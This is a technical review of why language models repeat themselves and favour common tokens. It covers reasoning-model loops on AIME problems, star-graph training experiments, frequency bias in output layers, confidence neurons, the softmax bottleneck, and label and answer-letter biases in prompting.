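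*Repetitions are not all alike* later accepted uncertainty as one of several sources of repetition. The Gemma 4 loops that Lazaridis and colleagues studied also fit the uncertainty explanation, since blocking a loop often left the model correcting itself endlessly instead of finding the missing title. But Ivgi and colleagues inferred uncertainty from the questions without measuring it. Mathematics problems allow a more direct test, because a model's accuracy on each problem shows how hard that problem is for it.

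### Reasoning models on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each temperature, of up to 30,000 tokens each. Developers made several of the models by distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, on text written by a larger model, the teacher. The table shows some of the results under greedy decoding.

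| Model | Teacher | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | | 4% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more than seven times as often as its teacher under greedy decoding. If it had learned the teacher's next-token distribution exactly, the two models would have produced the same text, so it must have learned a different distribution. Pipis and colleagues call this mismatch an error in learning. The gap in looping rates doesn't show what kind of error it was, but model size can't be the only factor, because the two 1.5-billion-parameter students looped at very different rates.

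Most models looped more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues divided each year's 30 problems into two sets of 15, and picked the five easiest and five hardest from each set by the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to its hard problems and 13% of responses to its easy ones. Difficulty may not be the whole reason, since hard problems can also need longer solutions, which leave more time for a loop to begin.

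Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then repeated "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. They reached the answer more often on easy problems.

### Why a hard step favours an easy one

Pipis and colleagues explain how a learning error could favour repetition. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text takes the right next step with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, it goes back over old ground, for example by restating the problem. The right step is a different one of $n$ possible steps in different problems, and the model can't tell which one applies. It has to use the same probabilities every time, $q_0$ for going back and $q_1$ to $q_n$ for the possible steps forward. Its average loss is

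$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

This is lowest when $q_0=p$ and every other $q_i=(1-p)/n$. The model learns exactly how often to go back, because that step looks the same everywhere, but it has to split the remaining probability evenly among the steps it can't tell apart.

If the probability of going back is $p=0.3$ and the model splits the remaining 0.7 evenly between two possible forward steps, each gets 0.35, so greedy decoding moves forward, though it may take the wrong step. With three possible steps, each gets only about 0.23, so greedy decoding goes back. If the model then reaches the same point with the same probabilities, it goes back again and loops, even though its training text favoured the right step over going back by 7 to 3.

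This may help explain why hyperfitting reduced loops while making predictions less accurate. A model that put the whole 0.7 probability on one of the three steps would often pick the wrong one, but it would move forward instead of looping.

The calculation treats a whole step as a single choice, while greedy decoding picks one token at a time. If all three possible steps began with "So", that token would have a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would pick it over "Wait" at 0.3. The model would then continue with one of the three steps. Pipis and colleagues say that the result applies directly to steps of several tokens, but greedy decoding can avoid the loop if the steps share their opening words.

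### Testing the idea on a star-shaped graph

Pipis and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial task in which they could control every probability. Each example described a graph in which a start node led to a hub with five separate paths leading out of it. The example listed the connections in random order and named the end of one path as the goal. It then showed a walk that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and returned to the start with probability 0.3.

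Returning to the start is easy to learn, and so is moving along a path, because each node on it has only one way forward. Choosing the correct path at the hub is harder, because the model has to trace the connections between the hub and the goal through the shuffled list. A model that couldn't do this would give each path a probability of 0.7/5, or 0.14, and returning to the start would be its most likely choice.

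An 85-million-parameter transformer behaved much as predicted when each path had four steps. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing a path at random. With two-step paths, the same kind of model learned the right choice and almost never looped.

When the task had more possible node labels, smaller models looped even with the short paths. Under greedy decoding, a 12-layer model never returned from the hub to the start, a two-layer model returned about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model returned about 53 times. This fits the AIME results, in which smaller models looped more.

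The small models also overestimated the probability of returning to the start. The true probability was 0.3, but the one-layer model's estimate averaged 0.53 over walks and the two-layer model's averaged 0.36. The calculation predicts exactly 0.3, so something else must have added to the error. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the models learnt the easy step too strongly, which resembles Guan and Huang's finding that models learn repetitive patterns first.

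These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models after a reader found a mistake in how the training code handled padding. This changed some details but not the main conclusions. The mistake didn't affect the AIME experiments.

### Making the same mistake again

Loops also occurred when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the task, the walk took a random path from the hub, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it had missed the goal. A perfect learner would give each of the five paths a probability of 0.2.

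The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but these errors persisted from one visit to the next. The path it favoured stayed the same between consecutive visits 80% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it visited its most-used path an average of 11.8 times and found the goal only 44% of the time. At higher temperatures, it found the goal about 99% of the time.

This pattern may involve more than copying an earlier choice. Pipis and colleagues point out that the model's second most likely path also stayed the same 60% of the time, although greedy decoding didn't choose it on those visits. But that path might have been the most likely one on an earlier visit, so copying could still explain part of the pattern.

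A learning error may also not be the cause here. A perfect learner would assign the paths equal probability, and a decoding rule that always broke ties the same way would choose the same path every time. Nothing in the training text taught the model to avoid a path that had already failed.

Pipis and colleagues eliminated the loops by lowering the training probability of each path by 0.1 after its first visit and sharing the difference among the untried paths. After one failed attempt, the tried path had a probability of 0.1 and each untried path had 0.225, a gap large enough to outweigh small errors. The model trained this way never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always found the goal. Developers might therefore reduce loops by training students on solutions in which the teacher tries something new after a failure.

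### What happened in real solutions

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's AIME solutions. One problem involved twelve letters paired into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The student model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word consisted of two letters in order.

They cut the solution off just before its final loop and let both models continue. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, while none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. This fits the idea that the student gave too little probability to steps that make progress.

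In the other problem, about numbers divisible by 22, the student reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in every greedy continuation. These are only two examples, and GPT-5's judgements may contain errors, but the method directly compares how two models continue the same text.

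### Why temperature leaves answers long

At the hub of the star-shaped graph, a model that can't tell the five paths apart assigns a probability of 0.3 to returning to the start and 0.14 to each path. Greedy decoding therefore always returns to the start. With sampling, the model returns 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 48% at 0.5, and the original 30% at 1. Raising the temperature shortens the loops, but even at 1 the right path has a probability of only 0.14, when it should have 0.7.

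The effect on length appeared in a version of the task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model found the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner would almost always have found it. In the task where a perfect learner gave every path the same probability, the model's errors were small, and its walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

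Real student models behaved more like the model with large errors. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops in the OpenThinker3 students, but they still wrote much longer solutions than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe raising the temperature as a stopgap, and suggest adding hints to the teacher's solutions at the points that are hard to learn.

### Loops of meaning

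A model can start repeating its reasoning before it repeats any exact words. The preprint *Circular Reasoning* tested this with 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some required long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places, and others involved logical paradoxes or puzzles with many dependent steps.

Duan, Pang and colleagues looked for repeated ideas by averaging a model's final-layer vectors over each sentence and sorting the averages into 200 groups. In a looping solution by a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the sentences began to cycle through the same few groups well before the wording repeated. During that stretch, the model was restating in new words what it had already written.

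They used this to predict loops of statements. A classifier scored each sentence's vector for its resemblance to looping text, and an alarm went off when the running total of the scores stayed high. Across eight models, the alarm caught 64% to 76% of loops before they began, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also flagged 24% to 34% of normal solutions. Looping and normal solutions were about equally common in this test. If only 5% of solutions looped, an alarm that caught 74% of loops and flagged 24% of normal solutions would raise about six false alarms for every correct one.

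*Circular Reasoning* found no significant relationship between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Distinguishing the two kinds of loop resolves part of the conflict.

| Models, from smallest to largest | Loops of statements | Loops of digits |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B, 32B | 45%, 37%, 36% | 17%, 19%, 14% |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B | 10%, 5%, 4% | 19%, 22%, 26% |

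Larger models in both families had fewer statement loops, as on AIME, but digit loops showed no consistent trend with size. Digit loops also seem to need a different explanation, since a correct calculation can require many repeated digits, which then fill the recent context. The evidence on distillation is mixed. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had far more statement loops than QwQ-32B (36% against 6%), but a newer 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had fewer than Qwen3-8B (6% against 10%).

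### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Antidoom, a method that retrains a model at the point where it begins to repeat. The method first runs the model on difficult problems at a low temperature and collects the loops. In each loop, it finds the first token of the first repeat and chooses up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's most probable tokens. It then trains the model to prefer those alternatives at that position. The training method comes from *Antislop*, a system for removing overused phrases.

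Liquid AI, the developer, reports that Antidoom reduced the loop rate of an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model from 10.2% to 1.4%.

Liquid AI's explanation is that an uncertain model falls back on tokens that training has made too probable, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Its evidence is weak. "The" began 11% of loops, more than any other token, but it is common in all text, and Liquid AI doesn't compare this figure with its frequency in ordinary text. "Alternatively" and "Wait" together began fewer than 6% of loops. Antidoom, like unlikelihood training, could also work regardless of what made those tokens probable.

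An independent test found a smaller effect. In *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jiguack reports applying the same training method to Qwen3.5-9B. On 153 mathematics problems, the loop rate fell from 48.4% to between 19.6% and 26.8%, depending on the training run. A mild repetition penalty alone, without retraining, lowered the rate more, to 12.4%, but the retrained models solved more problems (about 68%, compared with 63% with the penalty). This is one user's unreviewed work, and jiguack withdrew earlier results because most of the test problems had also been used to create training examples.

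### Uncertain before a loop, confident inside it

Models give the tokens in a loop high probabilities, which seems to conflict with the idea that they repeat themselves because they don't know how to continue. Xu and colleagues, in the LoopGuard preprint, describe looping as a low-entropy state that is hard to leave. *Circular Reasoning* found that entropy fell towards zero as a loop began. However, it also found unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait" just before loops of statements, and these words tend to occur where a model's next-token distribution is spread out.

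These findings are compatible if uncertainty helps to start a loop and self-reinforcement then raises the probabilities. The star-shaped graph experiment shows that a loop can also occur without self-reinforcement. In the version with exploration, the model's probability of returning to the start stayed near 0.3 however often it had already returned. Greedy decoding still looped, because every other option was less probable. When Pipis and colleagues replaced about one training example in a thousand with an endless loop, the probability of returning climbed towards 1 as the loop continued, so a small amount of looping text in training was enough to produce self-reinforcement.

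One of the AIME solutions suggests that the text of a loop can keep even a better model looping. In the divisibility problem, the teacher took over after the student had entered its final loop, and all five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped too. The teacher had escaped when it took over earlier in the same solution.

Entropy is also a poor measure of missing knowledge. A model asked for any girl's name should spread its probability widely even if it has learned many names, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Ivgi and colleagues note that uncertainty inside a model may not show in its logits, because repetition may already be the dominant prediction by the final layers. That may be true, but it makes their explanation hard to disprove, since neither high nor low entropy would count against it.

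Some loops start after the model has solved the problem. This happened with the Phi-4 models and with jiguack's untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which on 18 of the 153 problems gave the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. Pipis and colleagues' calculation could still apply if the step these models had failed to learn was when to stop, but nobody has tested this.

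## Why models favour common tokens

A language model can overuse common words without looping. In a study by Welleck and colleagues, for example, greedy predictions contained about 40% fewer distinct tokens than the real text. The decoding rule alone could cause this, or the model's probabilities could be wrong.

Suppose "tea" follows "a cup of" 60% of the time and "coffee" follows it 40% of the time. A model that gives the words these probabilities is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each word comes next. Greedy decoding would still write "tea" every time. Frequency bias is an error in the probabilities themselves, where the model gives too much probability to tokens that are common in the training text. A model with this bias might give "tea" a probability of 70% because "tea" is more common than "coffee" in that text.

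### Testing for frequency bias

To test for frequency bias, researchers can run a model over text that people wrote and that the model did not see in training. At each of the $N$ positions, the model gives token $i$ some probability of coming next. The average is

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(i \mid x_{<t})$$

In a calibrated model, this average matches $f_i$, the share of positions where token $i$ comes next. If "the" makes up 5% of the text but has an average probability of 6%, the model over-predicts it by a fifth. This test doesn't involve choosing tokens, so the decoding rule can't affect the result.

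However, errors in different contexts can cancel out. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.7 in places where it comes next 60% of the time, and 0.2 in equally many places where it comes next 30% of the time. Both averages are 0.45, so the model passes. Grouping the positions by predicted probability would reveal the two errors. Rare tokens also take a lot of text to check, since one may appear only about once in a million tokens.

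Even the model in Riley and Chiang's example, which ignores context completely, would pass the test. The test therefore measures bias but is a poor measure of how good the predictions are.

### How word frequency enters the logits

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, write a token's logit as

$$u_i = h \cdot w_i + b_i$$

where $h$ is the network's final vector, $w_i$ is the token's output vector and $b_i$ is the token's bias. The first term is a score for how well the token fits the context. The second is the same in every context.

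Suppose "car" is 100 times as common as "jalopy", and the context favours neither word. If each word's bias matches the log of its frequency, the biases differ by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. With no other candidates, "car" gets a probability of 0.99 and "jalopy" gets 0.01, so greedy decoding always picks "car". For greedy decoding to pick "jalopy", the context would have to raise its logit by more than 4.6 relative to that of "car". An increase of 5 would give "jalopy" a probability of about 0.6.

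This preference for "car" is correct if the context gives no information about which word comes next. It is a frequency bias if the gap between the two words' biases is too large, or if the model extracts too little information from the context. For example, if the context should give "jalopy" a lead of 5 but the model gives it only 3, the model favours "car" because it is common.

Ordinary training tends to set the biases correctly on average. At a single position, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b_i$ is

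$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b_i}\left(-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right) = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ came next and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the training text, this is $\bar{p}_i - f_i$. If the model gives "the" an average probability of 0.06 and its frequency is 0.05, the derivative is 0.01, so training lowers the bias of "the". The derivative reaches zero only when $\bar{p}_i = f_i$. A freely trained bias therefore makes a token's average probability equal its frequency in the training text, provided that training runs long enough and doesn't also penalise large biases. On a different kind of text, the two may not match.

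GPT-2 has no separate output bias, but its final normalisation layer can do a similar job. This layer subtracts the mean $m(x)$ from the entries of the vector $x$, divides them by their standard deviation $s(x)$, multiplies each by a learned weight in $\gamma$, and adds a learned vector $\beta$. The logit is then

$$u_i = \left(\frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} \odot \gamma\right)\cdot w_i + \beta \cdot w_i$$

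The last term doesn't depend on the context, so it acts as a token-specific bias. But it isn't completely free. In the smallest GPT-2, $\beta$ has only 768 entries for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\sum_i \bar{p}_i\, w_i = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

This is only 768 equations, so individual tokens can still have the wrong average probability as long as their errors cancel in these sums.

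### Where GPT-2 stores word frequency

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, tested this by removing $\beta$ from trained models. They ran each model over 5,000 passages of web text and averaged its predictions. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this average and the token frequencies in the training corpus, where zero means a perfect match.

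| GPT-2 model | Divergence with $\beta$ | Divergence without $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without $\beta$, the models gave rare tokens more probability and common tokens less. The effect was large in the smallest model and slight in the two largest, so those two must store most of their frequency information elsewhere.

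The same was true of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words and does have a separate output bias. Removing that bias from the smaller BERT raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing $\beta$ raised it to 0.39. So even when a model has a free bias for every token, that bias doesn't necessarily store frequency.

The divergence of 0.14 shows that GPT-2's average predictions are fairly close to the corpus frequencies, but it doesn't show which tokens receive too much probability. Some of the divergence may also come from the corpus, because GPT-2's training text isn't public and Kobayashi and colleagues used a reconstruction.

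They also generated text with a weaker $\beta$. In GPT-2 Large with top-p sampling at 0.9, halving $\beta$ raised the share of distinct word pairs from 0.30 to 0.36 and barely changed perplexity. MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human writing (maximum 1), rose from 0.90 to 0.91. Under pure sampling, however, the same change lowered MAUVE from 0.77 to 0.53. Top-p sampling discards many rare tokens, so a weaker $\beta$ probably helps by restoring some of them. If the model's own probabilities had strongly favoured common tokens, the change should have helped under pure sampling too.

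Weakening $\beta$ too much can cause repetition. With $\beta$ at 60% of its normal strength, GPT-2 Small wrote a list of prices that repeated "EUR" before every number. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this may happen because the change also suppresses punctuation and the end-of-text token, which are very common. Reducing a model's preference for common tokens therefore doesn't necessarily reduce repetition.

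### Neurons that adjust the model's confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of neuron in the last feed-forward layer that affect how strongly a model relies on token frequency. One kind, the token-frequency neuron, raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. For example, if "car" is 100 times as frequent as "jalopy" and such a neuron adds $0.5 \ln f_i$ to every logit, the odds of "car" against "jalopy" become 10 times higher.

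Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons mainly in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, because its training text had been public. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions were to the overall token frequencies in that text. One neuron moved the predictions towards those frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

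That conclusion doesn't follow from the neuron's behaviour. After "consists", a calibrated model might correctly give "of" a probability of 0.95, although "of" makes up only a few percent of all text. Moving this prediction towards the overall token frequencies would lower the probability of a common token, even though the model had no bias. Comparing each token's average predicted probability with its actual frequency would test for bias more directly.

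Entropy neurons, the other kind, change the model's confidence without directly favouring any token. They write in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so they hardly affect the logits directly. But they make the final vector longer, which increases $s(x)$ and shrinks the part of each logit that depends on the context. This flattens the next-token distribution, much as a higher temperature would.

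In GPT-2, the term $\beta \cdot w_i$ is not divided by $s(x)$, so an entropy neuron also gives frequency more weight relative to context. This may explain why entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small changed the distance between the predictions and the overall token frequencies more than token-frequency neurons did.

Both kinds of neuron respond to repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. The model became much more confident during the copy, and one entropy neuron became much more active. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model less confident that the repetition will continue. Disabling three induction heads, which copy earlier text, brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first 100 tokens, so these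 heads help to activate it.

Limiting the same neuron reduced entropy by up to 20% in naturally occurring repeats of six tokens. Another entropy neuron was active mainly at the start of a repeat, which could be useful when a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has "Mr." again, since a different name may follow.

Token-frequency neurons had the opposite effect in Pythia. Limiting any one of three such neurons raised entropy on repeated text, so they normally make the model more confident there. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test either kind of neuron during a loop that the model itself had generated. Entropy neurons could help a model leave a loop under random sampling, but they would rarely help under greedy decoding, because they hardly change which token ranks first.

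### Models learn single-token frequencies first

Token frequencies are among the first things a language model learns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by testing Pythia models on two kinds of artificial text. In unigram text, they drew each token independently according to its frequency in the training data. In bigram text, each token depended only on the one before it.

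In unigram text, each token is drawn at random according to its overall frequency, so a model that predicts from token frequencies alone does as well as possible. Once the model learns that "States" often follows "United", it does worse on this text, because the token after "United" is still random. If the loss on unigram text is low and then rises during training, this suggests that the model no longer relies on single-token frequencies alone.

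In models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, loss on both kinds of text reached a low point after about 64 to 256 training steps, earlier on unigram text. Loss then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. In the largest model, the later fall coincided with a growing ability to learn a text's statistics from the text itself.

Earlier and later work found the same order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that four models' predictions first approached the overall token frequencies and then moved away from them.

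*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training, reports that work from 2025 extends this to more model sizes and architectures. In that work, it says, models learn single tokens first, then pairs, then groups of three.

The early stage doesn't last, so it can't by itself explain a bias in a finished model. But *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens early and rare ones substantially later. When training stops, a model may be good at predicting where "car" appears but still poor at predicting where "jalopy" does.

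A model can give a rare word the right probability on average and still never write it. Suppose "jalopy" is the next word at one position in 10,000, and the model gives it a probability of 0.0001 everywhere. The average is exactly right, but greedy decoding never picks the word, even where the context makes it the obvious choice.

### Limits of the output layer

Another explanation is the geometry of the output layer. The smallest GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from a vector of 768 numbers, so it can't produce every combination of logits. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

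In an extreme case, the final vector is a single number $h$, and three tokens have output vectors of −1, 0 and 1. Their logits are $-h$, 0 and $h$, so the middle token can never rank above both of the others. With a bias of 1, it would rank first whenever $h$ is between −1 and 1.

Demeter and colleagues proved that, if the output layer has no bias terms, a token can never rank first when its output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. They suggested that this mostly affects infrequent words, which often have shorter vectors. They looked for words inside the hull in small recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, trained on Wikipedia text.

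In one network with 100-dimensional vectors, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text had an average peak of only 0.018%. A simple model based on counts of three-word sequences averaged 15.6% for its own top 500 from the same set of interior words. But the limit weakened as the vectors grew. In a stronger network, the average peak for interior words rose from 8.6% with 100 dimensions to 40% with 200.

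Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also works for models with biases. For each token, it searches for a final vector $h$ that satisfies

$$h \cdot w_i + b_i > h \cdot w_j + b_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

They found such a vector for every token in all seven language models they tested, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, mostly rare fragments and stray symbols. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no such tokens. These tests show that a suitable vector exists, although the network might never produce it.

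*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the bottleneck needn't affect greedy decoding. Even in two dimensions, any token can rank first if, for example, the output vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. The paper suggests that the bottleneck instead makes training harder, because the output layer compresses the error signal from the whole vocabulary into far fewer dimensions before it reaches the rest of the network.

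The bottleneck could still distort the probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues proved that if a model underestimates no token's log-probability by more than $\delta$, it overestimates no token's probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.049, an error that hardly matters for a token with a true probability of 0.6 but could make an impossible token look plausible. For impossible tokens the error can only add probability, which is the opposite of favouring common tokens.

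*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) suggests that the bottleneck isn't the main source of error. It measured how often each token followed each context in a sample, then fitted these distributions as closely as possible with logits of rank 2,560, the limit for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fit was far better than the predictions of even the largest trained models, so most of their error must have another cause.

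However, a small set of contexts is easier to fit than a large one, and the paper leaves open whether the result would hold for more contexts. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites other studies as evidence that the bottleneck does partly restrict models in practice.

### Tokens that GPT-2 hardly saw in training

The rarest tokens show how a model behaves when it has almost no examples to learn from. *GPT2 is unigram-ist*, a single-author blog post, describes a search for one final vector that would make GPT-2's output matrix reproduce the overall token frequencies, using versions of GPT-2 trained by Stanford researchers.

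The search worked well for most tokens, with a final divergence of 0.07 for the small model and 0.08 for the medium one. After 100 training steps, the divergence had already fallen to 0.15 and 0.21, which fits the evidence that models learn frequencies early. But the reconstruction consistently overestimated the frequencies of the rarest tokens, whose output vectors were clumped together. Tokens missing from the author's text sample received an artificial count, so the size of the overestimate is uncertain.

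The training rule offers an explanation for the clumping. Each update changes a token's output vector in proportion to

$$(y_i - p_i)\,h$$

If a token never comes next in the training text, $y_i$ is always 0, and every update pushes its vector away from the current $h$. All such tokens receive similar pushes, so their vectors end up close together. The pushes become very small as $p_i$ approaches zero, so these vectors soon barely change.

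GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens in its input and its output. If a rare token appears in the context, the later layers receive a vector they have had almost no training on, and the output can become erratic. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of failure, in which a model generates a rare token and its next predictions become much more uncertain. More training data helps only slowly, because it also brings in new rare items. Greedy decoding seldom picks rare tokens, so the risk comes mainly from random sampling and from prompts that already contain them.

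## Biases from the prompt and from later training

A model whose probabilities match ordinary text well can still favour certain answers when someone gives it a task. The cause may be the prompt or post-training, which uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn a base model into a chat or reasoning model.

### Labels that a prompt favours

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on tasks demonstrated by examples in the prompt. A prompt might label the film review "Subpar acting" as Negative and "Beautiful film" as Positive, then leave a new review for the model to label. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, reordering four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

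One reason is that the model tended to repeat answers from the examples. On a test of factual knowledge with four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the example answers, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did. The model also favoured answers from examples near the end of the prompt. When the examples were three positive reviews followed by one negative, it labelled almost 90% of new reviews Negative.

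Induction heads might explain both effects by copying the labels that followed "Sentiment:" in the examples, but Zhao and colleagues didn't examine the network to check.

GPT-3 was also biased towards labels that are common words. On a test with equal numbers of texts from 14 categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". "Book" may be the more likely word in web text, so this result need not reflect a frequency bias in the base model's probabilities. In that case, the model fails because this task makes all the categories equally likely.

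### Correcting the labels with an empty input

To measure these preferences, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which expresses no opinion. Ideally the model would give each label a probability of 0.5, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave Positive 0.618. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability it got for the empty input:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{empty}}}$$

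Suppose a real review gets 0.58 for Positive and 0.42 for Negative. The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. With two labels, the correction raises the threshold for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618. It can't help a model that gives good and bad reviews the same probabilities.

In the main experiments, they averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.

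| Task | Parameters | Examples in prompt | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 4 | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Film reviews | 175 billion | 4 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| News topics | 175 billion | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| 14 categories | 175 billion | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| Factual knowledge | 175 billion | 4 | 62.0% | 61.8% |

The paper's summary gives the largest gain as 30 percentage points, but the gain on the 14-category test was almost 38. There was little to correct where the model was already accurate.

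An input that looks empty may still carry information. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model deciding whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model may have a good reason to answer that the second follows from the first. Correcting for that answer as if it were a bias would then make the model's predictions worse.

### Favourite letters in multiple-choice tests

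In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that models also favour particular answer letters. They tested 20 models, including Llama-30B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The upper two rows of the table come from 1,000 questions in which each letter was correct equally often. For the lower two rows, they moved every correct answer to the same letter.

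| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B, share of answers | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, share of answers | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-30B, accuracy with all correct answers here | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy with all correct answers here | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With the answers in their original places, Llama-30B scored 53.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2%. Moving all the correct answers to A put Llama-30B ahead.

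A model that often picks A may be biased toward the letter or toward the first position in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues scrambled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and in another test removed them. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four options was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of the bias came from the letters. Some other models, including Llama-30B, still clearly favored certain positions.

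The letters' frequency in the training text doesn't seem to fully explain the bias, because Llama models of different sizes learned from the same text but favoured different letters.

One way to correct a model's preference for certain answer letters is to ask it real questions with the options in different orders. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 when the correct answer is A and 0.4 when it is B. The odds of A against B are 4 in the first order and 0.67 in the second. Their geometric mean, 1.63, estimates the preference for the letter A. Dividing both odds by 1.63 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.71 in either order. The preference is similar enough across questions that an estimate from a small sample can be used to correct the rest.

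These tests mostly used the probability of the first answer token. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares these probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned models write out, and argues that the models are more robust than the first-token test suggests.

Models still show letter preferences, though. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models favoured C when given four blank options. This is an extreme case, since the model has only the letters to choose between. Zheng and colleagues found that their correction mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of, so the bias probably matters less on questions a model can answer.

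### How raters could reduce variety

GPT-3 favored some labels over others even though it had no preference training. Preference training can add a different bias by narrowing the range of answers a model gives to open-ended requests. Developers collect human ratings of answers and train the model to produce answers that would score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

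Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people rate familiar wording too highly. They write the reward for an answer $y$, leaving out noise, as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

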